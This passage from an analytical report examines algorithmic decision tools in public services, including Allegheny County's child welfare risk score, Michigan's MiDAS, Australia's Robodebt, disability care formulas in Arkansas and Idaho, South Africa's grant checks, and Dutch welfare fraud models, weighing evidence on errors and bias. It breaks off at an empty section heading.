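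The rates of investigation are consistent with that complaint. In 2017 about 10% of reports got no score, because the county held little more than basic details such as age and address for the people involved. Under the first version, staff investigated only 23% of reports without a score, a lower share than in any score category. But these families also had no known history of child welfare cases or arrests, which would be a reason to worry less about them even without a model.

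The second version of the tool dropped the data on public benefits, because those records had changed since the developers built the model. It also dropped most behavioural health records and added birth records, which cover richer families too. These changes weaken Eubanks's criticism of the use of benefits data, but the tool still uses jail, juvenile probation and child welfare records.

The best evidence that the score reflects more than poverty comes from hospital records, which the model wasn't trained to predict. The rate of hospital visits for self-inflicted injury or suicide was 0.65% among children who scored 20 and 0.03% among those who scored 1. Age may explain some of the difference, since the county says that many high-scoring children are older.

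Poverty may also contribute to neglect. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) cites recent evidence that the link between poverty and maltreatment is causal. If so, a model that responds to poverty is at least partly picking up a real risk, but money might help more than an investigation. According to the county's 2024 review, parents, lawyers and social workers in discussion groups about such models also suggested that money might help more.

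Eubanks and the county also disagreed about overrides. She wrote that the county dismissed 30% of the highest-risk cases as baseless, and took this as a sign of a high error rate. But supervisors override the software before anyone has investigated, so an override shows only that they disagreed with it. Eubanks had better support for writing that a high score "automatically triggers" an investigation. The county called this claim false, but wrote on its own web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, that allegations with the highest scores "must be investigated".

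### Did the tool widen the racial gap?

Black children receive high risk scores from the tool more often than white children do. Up to the end of 2017, 47% of Black children and 39% of white children scored 15 or more. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared screeners' decisions over four years with the results of using the tool alone. The tool alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children investigated. The screeners reduced this gap to 9 points.

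The county then told the researchers that the data contained errors in the children's identification numbers. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (2022) describes how the researchers reran the study with the county's preferred data. According to the researchers' GroupLens summary, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), the tool's recommendations were more racially unequal than the workers' decisions in both analyses.

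Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 79,725 neglect reports from January 2010 to September 2019 to see what changed after the county introduced the tool. Before the tool, screeners investigated reports involving Black children 11 percentage points more often than those involving white children. Afterwards, this gap shrank by 3.3 points. The racial gap in the share of reports that led to a child's removal within three months shrank by about 1.7 points, or 48%.

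This design assumes that the gap in investigations would otherwise have stayed about the same. The trends before 2016 support that, but another effort to reduce disparities at the same time could have contributed. For removals, the researchers also used abuse reports as a comparison, since the county investigates all of them whatever the score, and got similar results. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool, so they have an interest in its success.

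The two studies' findings can both be true. Before the tool was introduced, screeners treated Black and white children with the same score differently, especially when the score was high. The tool's default made them treat those children more alike, which reduced the racial gap. But because more Black children have high scores, following the tool in every case would widen the gap again.

Rittenhouse and colleagues call the Carnegie Mellon comparison "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the tool to work without people. That is a fair defence of how the county has used the tool, but it is less reassuring about future use. In 2019 the county wrote that it was considering a "stronger approach" to get staff to agree with very high and very low scores more often.

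### The county's evaluations

The county paid Stanford University for two before-and-after evaluations. The first compared about 31,000 children reported before the tool was introduced with about 34,000 reported afterwards. It found no overall increase in investigations, but a larger share of the children investigated needed further help. The racial gap in case openings also narrowed, mainly because the county opened more cases on white families. NCCPR (2019), a group that campaigns against unnecessary removals, objected that this meant labelling more white parents as abusers. Opening a case isn't a finding of abuse, so that wording is too strong, but a smaller gap doesn't mean that Black families are better off.

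The second evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023), compared the same earlier period with October 2019 to March 2021. The share of neglect reports investigated rose by 2 percentage points. Removals within 180 days of an investigation fell by 2.7 points, but they also fell by 1.5 points after abuse reports, where the tool played no part in the decision.

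The county's summary, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024), reports that the racial gap fell by 32% in investigations, 92% in opened cases and 100% in removals. Only the figure for opened cases was statistically significant. The county's 2024 review repeats the percentages without mentioning this. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince themselves concluded that racial differences had generally narrowed but not disappeared, and warned that they couldn't fully separate the tool's effects from those of policy changes or the pandemic.

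A randomised trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado, avoids the problem of other changes over time. Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills randomly varied whether workers could see the score, and found that access to it reduced hospital visits for child injuries. *Better Together?* (2025) reports that it also reduced investigations of Black children by 13 percentage points. But Black children made up only about 4% of those involved with the system, so this estimate is imprecise. The Colorado workers also weren't shown a default decision, the part of Allegheny's tool that seems to have affected racial disparities most.

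The Allegheny model and all the studies that use removals to judge its accuracy share a weakness, which is that a removal is something the system does to a family, just as an arrest is something the police do. The county argues that removals are reasonably independent of its staff, because a judge decides and every party has a lawyer. But Rittenhouse and colleagues cite a Michigan study in which reports about Black children were 55% more likely to lead to foster care than reports about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. If Allegheny's courts and investigators have a similar bias, the model has learned some of it.

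### The ACLU's criticism

In 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group published *The Devil is in the Details*, which analysed choices the developers had made. According to an incident database's summary, *Pennsylvania County's Family Screening Tool Allegedly Exhibited Discriminatory Effects*, the analysis found that the tool recommended Black families for investigation at higher rates and gave higher scores to households with disabled residents. The MacArthur Foundation, which funds both groups, explains that behavioural health data often reveal a disability. The analysis also criticised the county for judging people by association and giving them no way to amend past data.

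Association matters partly because the tool shows only the highest score among a household's children. If each child had an independent 15% chance of scoring 18 or more, the high-risk range, a family with three children would have a 39% chance of reaching it, compared with 15% for a family with one. The real difference is smaller because siblings share much of the same family record. Reports about Black children tend to involve more children, so this rule may add to the racial gap even though race isn't an input.

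The complaint about past data is only partly right, because the county must delete unfounded child welfare reports after about 16 months, and the model can't use them after that. But a 2022 AP investigation reported that families and their lawyers aren't allowed to know the scores. A parent who can't see the score has little chance of noticing a mistake in the records behind it.

### The digital poorhouse

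Eubanks calls systems like these a "digital poorhouse", after the institutions that once confined people who needed public help. She argues that the systems ration help, police the poor, and let officials treat political choices, such as how much housing to build, as technical problems of sorting people.

Los Angeles best fits the part about rationing. A ranking can make a shortage look fair and well managed, while everyone on the list has to disclose intimate facts to be considered for a home that most may never get. But the software didn't cause the shortage. If LAHSA deleted every score, it would have the same number of homes to offer and would still have to choose who gets them. Eubanks can reply that the city shouldn't accept the shortage as given, but that is an argument for building more housing and doesn't help a caseworker decide whom to house now.

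Indiana fits this pattern less well because, although the state did restrict help, it did so through deadlines and lost documents. Its decision to replace caseworkers was also not hidden behind a formula but made publicly, as a political choice.

Allegheny County is the best example of what Eubanks calls policing the poor, because the county has extensive records only on people who have used public services or been in trouble. It also provides the strongest evidence against her argument. The old system was unfair too. Before the tool, screeners investigated 48% of the lowest-risk reports, of which only 1% led to foster care, and took no action on 27% of the highest-risk ones. The tool has mainly changed which families the county investigates, not how many, and the racial gap has probably narrowed.

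The county's defenders also point out that it owns the tool, publishes the list of inputs and pays for outside evaluations. Northpointe has never been that open about COMPAS. In 2018 Eubanks complained that the county had refused to give her the weights, without which nobody could tell whether an input raised or lowered a score. In *Response to Independent Reviews of the Hello Baby Predictive Risk Model* (2020), the county said that the weights of a different model, used in a separate programme for new parents, were available on request.

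Publishing documents hasn't made the score easy to understand, even for the people who use it. In an early survey, 89% of call screeners said they understood what was in the data sources. But researchers who interviewed and observed screeners for a 2022 study, summarised in the county's review, found that the screeners didn't know which data the model used or how it weighted them. Some had rerun the tool with slightly different details to work this out.

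Eubanks's argument is strongest when it addresses how the county uses a prediction. In 2019 the county noted that many of the highest-scoring children were older, and that reports about them often didn't sound like abuse to its staff. It suggested diverting these children from the child welfare system to other support. The same score could then lead to an offer of help instead of an investigation, if the county had enough help to offer.

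## What happens when software cuts benefits or raises debts by fixed rules?

Michigan, Australia, Arkansas, Idaho and South Africa managed benefits with software that, like Indiana's, applied fixed rules and made no predictions. Most of the rules were simple arithmetic. Michigan's software still produced more than 20,000 false findings of fraud, and Australia's led the government to demand A$1.76 billion that it had no legal right to claim.

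### False fraud findings in Michigan

In 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency switched on a $47 million computer system called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System). By August 2015 it had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. According to Bridge Michigan, the state later acknowledged that it had failed to have a person double-check the system's conclusions and had automatically charged claimants large fines and penalties.

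Many findings began with a mismatch between wage records and what a claimant had reported. The agency often had only quarterly wage totals, which it spread evenly over the weeks. Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a week for the first 6 weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job, and claims unemployment benefits for the other 7. Her $6,000 averages out to about $462 a week, so she appears to have had $462 of unreported pay in every week she claimed.

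MiDAS also accused people of fraud based on incomplete information, because of a fault in importing data. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that the Detroit Free Press found this in state records. Even a real mismatch doesn't show fraud, since a claimant may have filled in a form wrongly.

The agency later rechecked 22,427 of the cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). That rate covers only the cases the computer decided alone, though people often quote it for everything MiDAS flagged. Staff had some involvement in about 28,000 others. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that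 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 47.5%. If that rate held for the rest of the 28,000, about two thirds of all the findings were wrong.

Staff involvement may therefore have helped, though clearly not enough. But the two groups of cases could have differed in other ways. Averaging quarterly wages accounted for 72% of the reversals in the second group, and the US Department of Labor has since disallowed the practice.

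In the averaging cases, the agency dropped the finding unless an employer supplied weekly wages, which many employers were slow to do, so a reversal doesn't prove that the person was entitled to every payment. But the agency had accused these people of fraud without the evidence to show it.

The state fund for fraud penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), and legislators took $10 million from it to help balance the budget. Not all of the fund's money came from false findings. In the second group, the agency owed a refund in only 13% of the reversed cases. It owed nothing in the rest, often because it hadn't yet collected anything.

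Many people couldn't contest the accusation in time. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports the state auditor's finding that the agency had failed to notify them properly in 2014. When people did appeal, only 8% of the fraud findings were upheld.

Claimants sued in 2015, in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. The Michigan Supreme Court limited the case in 2019 to people from whom the agency had first collected money on or after March 9, 2015, and in 2022 it let them seek damages (State of Michigan, *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud*, 2022).

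In January 2024 a judge approved a $20 million settlement with Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency for about 3,000 people, who got back more than the agency had taken from them (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The agency initially estimated that its automated system, MiDAS, had affected more than 40,000 people (MIRS, 2024, *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*). The settlement did not cover people from whom the agency had started collecting before a cutoff date.

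### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services made the same averaging mistake on a much larger scale. From about July 2015 to November 2019, it took people's incomes from tax records, spread them evenly over fortnights, and compared the result with the income they had reported while on benefits. The scheme became known as Robodebt.

Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses his job, and then spends 13 fortnights on benefits with no earnings. He reports all of this correctly. His income for the year is A$26,000, so averaging gives A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. To see what debt this creates, suppose the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. (These rates are invented.)

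| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit he received | none claimed | A$600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | none claimed | A$200 |
| Apparent overpayment | none | A$400 |

Over 13 fortnights, he appears to owe A$5,200 but owes nothing. Averaging is reliable for someone who earns the same amount all year, but people who need benefits for part of a year usually have incomes that vary. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the data for a later inquiry, warned about this in 2017. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he recalled thinking at the time that "they can't possibly have done that".

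Before Robodebt, compliance officers examined the file and could ask employers for information when deciding whether a debt existed. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the department's figure themselves, according to a passage from the inquiry's report reprinted by Self-Employed Australia. That could mean finding payslips from a job that had ended years before. If they didn't disprove it, the department automatically raised a debt and could add a 10% penalty.

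*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Federal Court of Australia, 2026) gives the fullest recent account of the scale. The government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, taking it from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. Some of these people had been overpaid, as the department found when it later recalculated their debts properly, so the total demanded unlawfully is more than the amount that people didn't owe.

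A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. Commissioner Catherine Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in a government statement (Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*).

Her report also showed that officials had known of the problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, government lawyers advised that averaging might be unlawful because the law required actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, signed a document stating that the law would need to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards did not mention averaging. It claimed that no legislation was necessary and, falsely, that the department would assess income the same way as before. The government expected the wider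 package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

The government settled a class action for about A$112 million in 2021. The Royal Commission later published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers hadn't seen, and two claimants sought to reopen the case. They argued that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to its legality.

On June 23, 2026, Justice Beach approved a new settlement of up to A$548.5 million on top of the first. It includes A$475 million in compensation, with the rest for legal and administrative costs. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people registered. Those who repaid more than they owed can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving harm. Most other eligible people can get A$1,000 if they show they suffered a loss.

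Anyone with a larger claim can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. People who became ill after the death of someone close to them can also claim, if a Robodebt contributed to that death. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* schedules the fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027 and the first individual payments for mid-2028. Because the case settled, no court will decide whether the officials' conduct amounted to misfeasance in public office, as the claimants alleged.

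### Hours of care in Arkansas

Arkansas and Idaho used formulas to decide how much help disabled people could have at home. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018) tells the story of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair. She needs help getting out of bed, going to the bathroom and bathing. When she joined the Arkansas programme in 2008, assessors decided how often a carer should visit.

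In January 2016 the state began using a formula to make that decision. A nurse still visited, but now worked through 286 questions on a computer. The formula used the answers to sort people into levels of need, and everyone at a level got the same number of hours, according to a Guardian report copied in the AI Incident Database. Under such a system, a one-point difference can greatly reduce someone's care if it moves them to a lower level.

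Seven people sued in January 2017, saying the change had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. During the case, their lawyers at Legal Aid of Arkansas discovered that the company installing the software had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy. The Markup (2020) reports that this lowered the hours of hundreds of people. Someone with cerebral palsy could not have detected the mistake from the letter giving her new hours.

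In February 2017 a judge stopped the state from cutting the seven claimants' hours, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld his order. In May 2018 the judge barred the state from using the formula for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly, because its public notice hadn't explained how much the method was changing. Davis's *DHS found in contempt over rule changes* reports that he found the state in contempt about a week later. The May ruling was about public notice, so the state could adopt the same formula again if it announced it correctly.

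The state had a reasonable case for using some kind of formula, because nurses working without one may give different numbers of hours to people with the same needs. Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court ordered information* says the federal government had approved the combined programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. After the ruling, a federal official wrote that Arkansas couldn't let nurses use their discretion instead (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*). None of this excuses a formula that overlooks cerebral palsy. The state could have caught that error by comparing the formula's results with the nurses' earlier decisions.

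In 2023 the state paid $460,000 to settle another lawsuit over the programme, which alleged that the state had improperly reduced or ended people's care (Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023)).

### Idaho's secret budgets

Idaho used a formula to set annual budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. In July 2011 the state changed the formula's weights, and many people's budgets fell, by as much as 42% according to the complaint quoted by Courthouse News. The notices gave the new amount but no reason for it. One of the lawyers told the ACLU in an interview that when they asked how the state had arrived at the figures, they were told it was a trade secret. The lawyers sued in January 2012, in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and within weeks the judge ordered the state to disclose the formula.

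An assessor filled in a form about the person's needs. The calculation turned out to be a sum, in which the software started with a fixed amount and raised or lowered it for each answer. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) gives the example of a woman whose calculation began at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, for a subtotal of $30,167.94 before adjusting for her other needs.

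The serious errors were in the data behind those amounts. Idaho had derived them statistically from 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010, after throwing out about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Another 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nobody in the state's systems, and many of the rest were incomplete or absurd, including one with a budget of $24 million. The software could use only 733 records, about 21%.

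The state replied that 733 records were enough. They could have been if the other records had been missing at random, but so many were missing from the area around the city of Caldwell that it was substantially underrepresented.

Idaho's own staff estimated that the tool set budgets too low for 10% to 15% of participants. The state argued that participants spent less than their budgets on average. Judge Winmill answered that averages "do not negate specifics" and that hundreds of people could still have too little, a number the state had never checked. Until the state abolished the process, a person could review a disputed budget, and 62% of reviewed budgets went up.

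Participants could still appeal, but few could manage it. A programme manager first decided whether someone needed more money for "health and safety", a phrase the state had never defined, and didn't explain refusals. If the case reached a hearing, the hearing officer could not change the budget. Nearly 39% of participants had no legal guardian, and the state generally paid nobody to help them appeal.

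They also couldn't use the assessment booklet as evidence. Its publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, said copying would cost it money and let people prepare their answers. Winmill thought a court could protect the publisher by limiting who saw the relevant pages. He held that the risk of wrongly cutting someone's care mattered more, since a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

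In March 2016 the judge ruled that the tool was so unreliable that it violated participants' right to due process. He ordered the state to plan improvements and regular tests, define its standard, give reasons for refusals, and ensure that everyone who appealed had a competent helper. A settlement later that year required a new budget model.

Idaho still doesn't have a replacement. It missed a deadline in June 2022. Its proposed replacement relied on an assessment whose user's manual was also proprietary, and in 2023 the court objected to that secrecy too (Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023)). ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, updated in November 2025, reports that the court has appointed a special master to speed things up. The two sides blame each other. A January 2026 paper published by the Idaho Legislature says the state was about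 to finish in early 2022, when the claimants' lawyers raised new concerns.

### Bank checks in South Africa

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to people with almost no income. The government introduced it in May 2020, during the pandemic. Under regulations from April 2022, people could apply only online, and software checked their bank accounts and government databases for signs of other income.

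The bank check could treat any deposit as income. Mark Gaffley, a legal scholar, explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that the money might be a loan or belong to someone else. If a woman's sister sends her R700 to pass on to their mother, the check can put her over the income limit of R624 a month.

Gaffley reports that the number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, and attributes the drop to the new application process. Software errors can't explain all of it, because some people were presumably over the income limit and others couldn't apply online.

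Two campaign groups, the Institute for Economic Justice (IEJ) and #PayTheGrants, took the government to court in 2023. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated checks. It ordered the government to accept applications in person and to raise both the grant and the income limit over time. The court also required the government to let people submit new evidence when they appeal, as Fasken's *Breaking Barriers* (2025) explains.

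The government appealed. At the hearing on August 25, 2026, the Treasury warned that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year (Damons 2026, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). That is an argument against paying more people a larger grant, but it has little bearing on whether a loan from a relative is income. The judges asked whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online.

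The court had still not ruled by November 25, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). About 8 million people now receive the grant, which the government has extended to March 2028. Its plan for a permanent basic income payment is delayed until the court rules.

### Why appeals found what testing had not

Agencies in three of these places recorded, or opponents have reported, how often a second look changed the result.

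| Decisions looked at again | Share changed in the person's favour |
| --- | --- |
| Michigan, fraud findings made by computer alone | 93% |
| Michigan, fraud findings with some staff involvement | 47.5% |
| Idaho, budgets reconsidered by a person | 62% |
| South Africa, appeals against refusal (campaigners' figure) | about 1% |

These error rates aren't comparable. People in Idaho asked for a review because they thought their budgets were too low, so 62% probably overstates the share of budgets that were wrong.

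The low success rate of appeals in South Africa doesn't show that the software was accurate, because the appeals used the same bank and database checks as the original decisions. Those checks can't show that a deposit was a loan. allAfrica's *SRD Grant Battle Reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026) reports that the campaigners told the court the databases wrongly excluded people 33% of the time. If that is anywhere near right, far more than 1% of appeals should have succeeded.

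Elsewhere, reviewing the software's decisions worked because someone considered information that the software didn't have. The agencies could have done such reviews themselves before applying the rules to everyone. In Michigan, about nine in ten of the computer's findings were wrong, so checking ten at random would probably have revealed the problem. In Idaho, a manager testified that the state had always meant to test its tool regularly, but had stopped on legal advice during the lawsuit that exposed the tool's faults.

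A plain explanation would also have helped. If the department had told the man in the Robodebt example that it had divided his annual pay by 26, he could have spotted the mistake at once. Instead, the department gave recipients an income total and a period that didn't always match the time they had worked, and they had to find evidence to dispute the total.

Even successful appeals didn't always lead an agency to fix the rule. Australian tribunal members rejected income averaging in many cases while Robodebt was running, but the government kept using it for everyone else until November 2019, the month the class action began.

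## Do models that pick welfare claimants for fraud checks discriminate?

The Robodebt and MiDAS accusations rested on faulty arithmetic. Other agencies use fraud risk models to estimate how likely each claimant is to have broken the rules, then send staff to check the people with the highest scores. Outsiders who have managed to examine such models have found that they flag some groups, such as migrants, women or parents, much more often than others. Few agencies publish the results of their checks by group, so it is harder to tell whether the flags are also wrong more often for those groups.

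### How a fraud risk model works

A developer trains a model on an agency's files from past investigations, usually to predict whether an investigator would find a violation. A violation can be an honest mistake on a form as well as fraud. The model then scores everyone now on benefits, and investigators work down from the highest score until they run out of time.

Because the number of checks is fixed, whether a person is checked depends only on their place on the list. If a city can check 1,000 of its 30,000 claimants, it will treat 1,000 people as suspects whether 10,000 have broken the rules or only ten.

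The files can mislead the model if the agency chose different groups for investigation in different ways. Suppose 20% of men and 20% of women on benefits have broken a rule. The city checks 500 men at random and finds 100 violations. It also checks 500 women whom neighbours have reported, and finds 200, because the tips are often right. A model trained on these files will treat women as twice as risky as men.

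The next year the city follows the model and checks 900 women and 100 men, this time without tips. It finds 180 violations among the women and 20 among the men, which is the same rate. Anyone who counts only cases will conclude that women are nine times as likely to cheat, and may check even more of them. This feedback problem arises because groups that an agency checked more in the past account for more of its recorded cases.

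Someone who instead compares the share of checks that found a violation will get 20% for both sexes and can correct the model. But this works only while the city keeps checking enough men. If it stops, it will have no records showing that the model was wrong about them. Regular random checks are the simplest way to prevent this.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the best-known European case, the Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents over childcare benefits. It used a risk model to help choose whom to check, but harsh recovery rules caused most of the financial damage.

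The model scored applications for the benefit, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. One of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. Critics also objected to the use of income. How large a role the model played remains unclear, according to Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom. Staff selected many other families without it, for example because they used a childcare agency that the tax authority suspected of fraud.

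The consequences for a family didn't depend on how the authority had found it. Suppose a year of childcare cost €10,000, of which the benefit covered €9,000 and the parent owed €1,000. If she could prove payment of only €800 of her share, the authority could demand the entire €9,000 back. It also refused normal payment plans to parents it accused of intent or gross negligence. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the affair in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later.

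If the authority had removed nationality from the model, a different mix of parents would have faced the same ruinous demands. With the same model but proportionate recovery rules, foreign parents would still have faced unfair scrutiny, but they would not have owed €9,000 over a missing €200.

### The SyRI judgment

The Dutch government had a second system, SyRI (System Risk Indication), which combined personal data from many agencies to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The authorities used it in particular neighbourhoods, mostly poor ones. They kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that people could otherwise change their behaviour to avoid detection. They also didn't have to tell people that SyRI had flagged them.

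In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that the state had a legitimate interest in fighting fraud, but held that the law was not transparent enough for anyone to check how the model worked or whether it discriminated. It did not find that SyRI had discriminated, but it counted the secrecy against the government.

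### Inside Rotterdam's model

Journalists obtained much more from Rotterdam. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities the reporters contacted, only Rotterdam would share its code. The city later handed over the trained model too. It refused to release the training data, but then accidentally included them in the code of a web page of charts.

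The consulting firm Accenture helped build the model, which Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021 to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. The city treated the top 10% as high risk and investigated about 1,000 people a year from the top of the list. The model combined 500 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about a person. Each new tree corrected errors left by the earlier ones.

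The model had 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood and the length of a person's last relationship. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a republished WIRED article on the joint investigation, reports that 54 of them were caseworkers' subjective judgments. For one of these, the software recorded only whether a caseworker had written anything, so "shows desire to achieve results" had the same effect as "shows no desire to achieve results". Another input was a numerical code for the person's language. Half the people in the data had the code 0, and the city didn't know what it meant.

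The reporters compared the model's scores for real groups, such as parents and non-parents. They also scored two copies of the data that differed in only one trait. For example, they listed everyone as a man in one copy and as a woman in the other, so any difference in scores came from sex alone.

| Comparison | Method | Chance of a high-risk score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor Dutch against good Dutch | Only the language inputs changed | 2.2 times as high |
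| Women against men | Only sex changed | 1.25 times as high |
| Parents against non-parents | Real groups | Slightly more than twice as high |
| People with and without money problems | Real groups | More than twice as high |
| Migrant mothers against single Dutch men | Several traits changed | More than five times as high |

Being a parent explained little of the gap between parents and non-parents. When the reporters changed the data so that everyone had one child, and left everything else the same, about 11% of people scored above the high-risk threshold, compared with 10% in the original data. Language was a more serious problem, because it is a strong proxy for ethnic background and had a large effect by itself.

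Youth raised scores more than any other trait, but only 52 of the 12,707 past investigations in the training data involved people under 27. A representative sample would have included about 880. The investigations had started from a mix of random selection, anonymous tips and checks on whole categories of people, which could produce the misleading pattern in the earlier example.

The city's own evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than random selection. About 21% of randomly checked recipients had broken a rule, so if "accurate" means the share of checks that found a broken rule, the figure for people the model selected was roughly 32%. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results for the reporters, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh, but by that estimate about two in three of the people the model selected had done nothing wrong.

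The biggest gap in the investigation is that Rotterdam wouldn't release the results of its checks by group. The reporters could show that the model flagged women more often, but not whether women had broken the rules more often. As Lighthouse Reports acknowledges, a useful model would probably give some groups higher scores than others. But the language inputs would be hard to defend on that ground. Many violations were failures to report small changes through a procedure that recipients often didn't understand, so a model could easily learn to treat poor Dutch as a sign of dishonesty.

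Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had shown much the same. It had changed the model's inputs four times before suspending it in 2021. The city's code included a test for whether the model flagged some groups too often. The city told the reporters that it had never run that test but had run similar checks.

### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam's Smart Check is a better test of whether good intentions are enough to prevent discrimination. The city wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants, find more real problems among those it did, and avoid bias. It chose a type of model that is relatively easy to explain, used only 15 inputs, left out sex and nationality, and gave its documents to Lighthouse Reports as soon as they asked.

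The model predicted whether an application deserved investigation. Its training data came from past investigations, and the city admitted that the label involved subjective judgment. These are the first version's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

| | Dutch | Not Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
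| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |

The model's flags were right more often for non-Dutch applicants, so by that measure it was harsher on Dutch applicants, although by the other measures it was harsher on non-Dutch ones. The COMPAS dispute involved the same conflict. It arises here because the labels marked about 60% of non-Dutch applicants as worth investigating, compared with 47% of Dutch applicants.

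Amsterdam chose to equalise the measure in the last row of the table because it wanted needless investigations to fall equally on every group. It then tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, which staff rechecked without any consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The city's existing manual process had different biases. Staff wrongly investigated women more often than men, and Dutch applicants slightly more often than others.

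To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. Suppose the files cover 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them worth investigating, and 100 Western applicants, 45 of them worth investigating. A developer can count each of the 60 as 0.875 of a person and each of the other 40 as about 1.19, and do the reverse for the Western applicants. Both groups then have a weighted share of 52.5%, and nationality no longer helps to predict the label. (The numbers are invented, but Amsterdam's weights worked in these directions.)

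When the city tested the new version on the same applications, most of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants disappeared. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, because the city had corrected only for nationality.

From June to August 2023, Amsterdam used the reweighted model on every new application. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations than before, which were hardly any better at finding problems. In November the city announced that it was abandoning the model.

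The model probably led to extra investigations because its scores were too high for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training files were labelled "worth investigating", whereas the manual process had flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have fixed this. Nobody has fully explained why the bias reversed. The applicants in the summer of 2023 may have differed from earlier ones, in which case a correction that suited the old data would have overshot. Three months of applications may also have been too few to give stable results.

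Amsterdam's failed pilot shows that passing a fairness test on old data is weak evidence about how a model will behave in use, though it doesn't prove that a fair model is impossible. The city discovered the failure in three months because it kept measuring errors by group after the launch, which Rotterdam had not done in a way it could publish.

### Sweden, France and the United Kingdom

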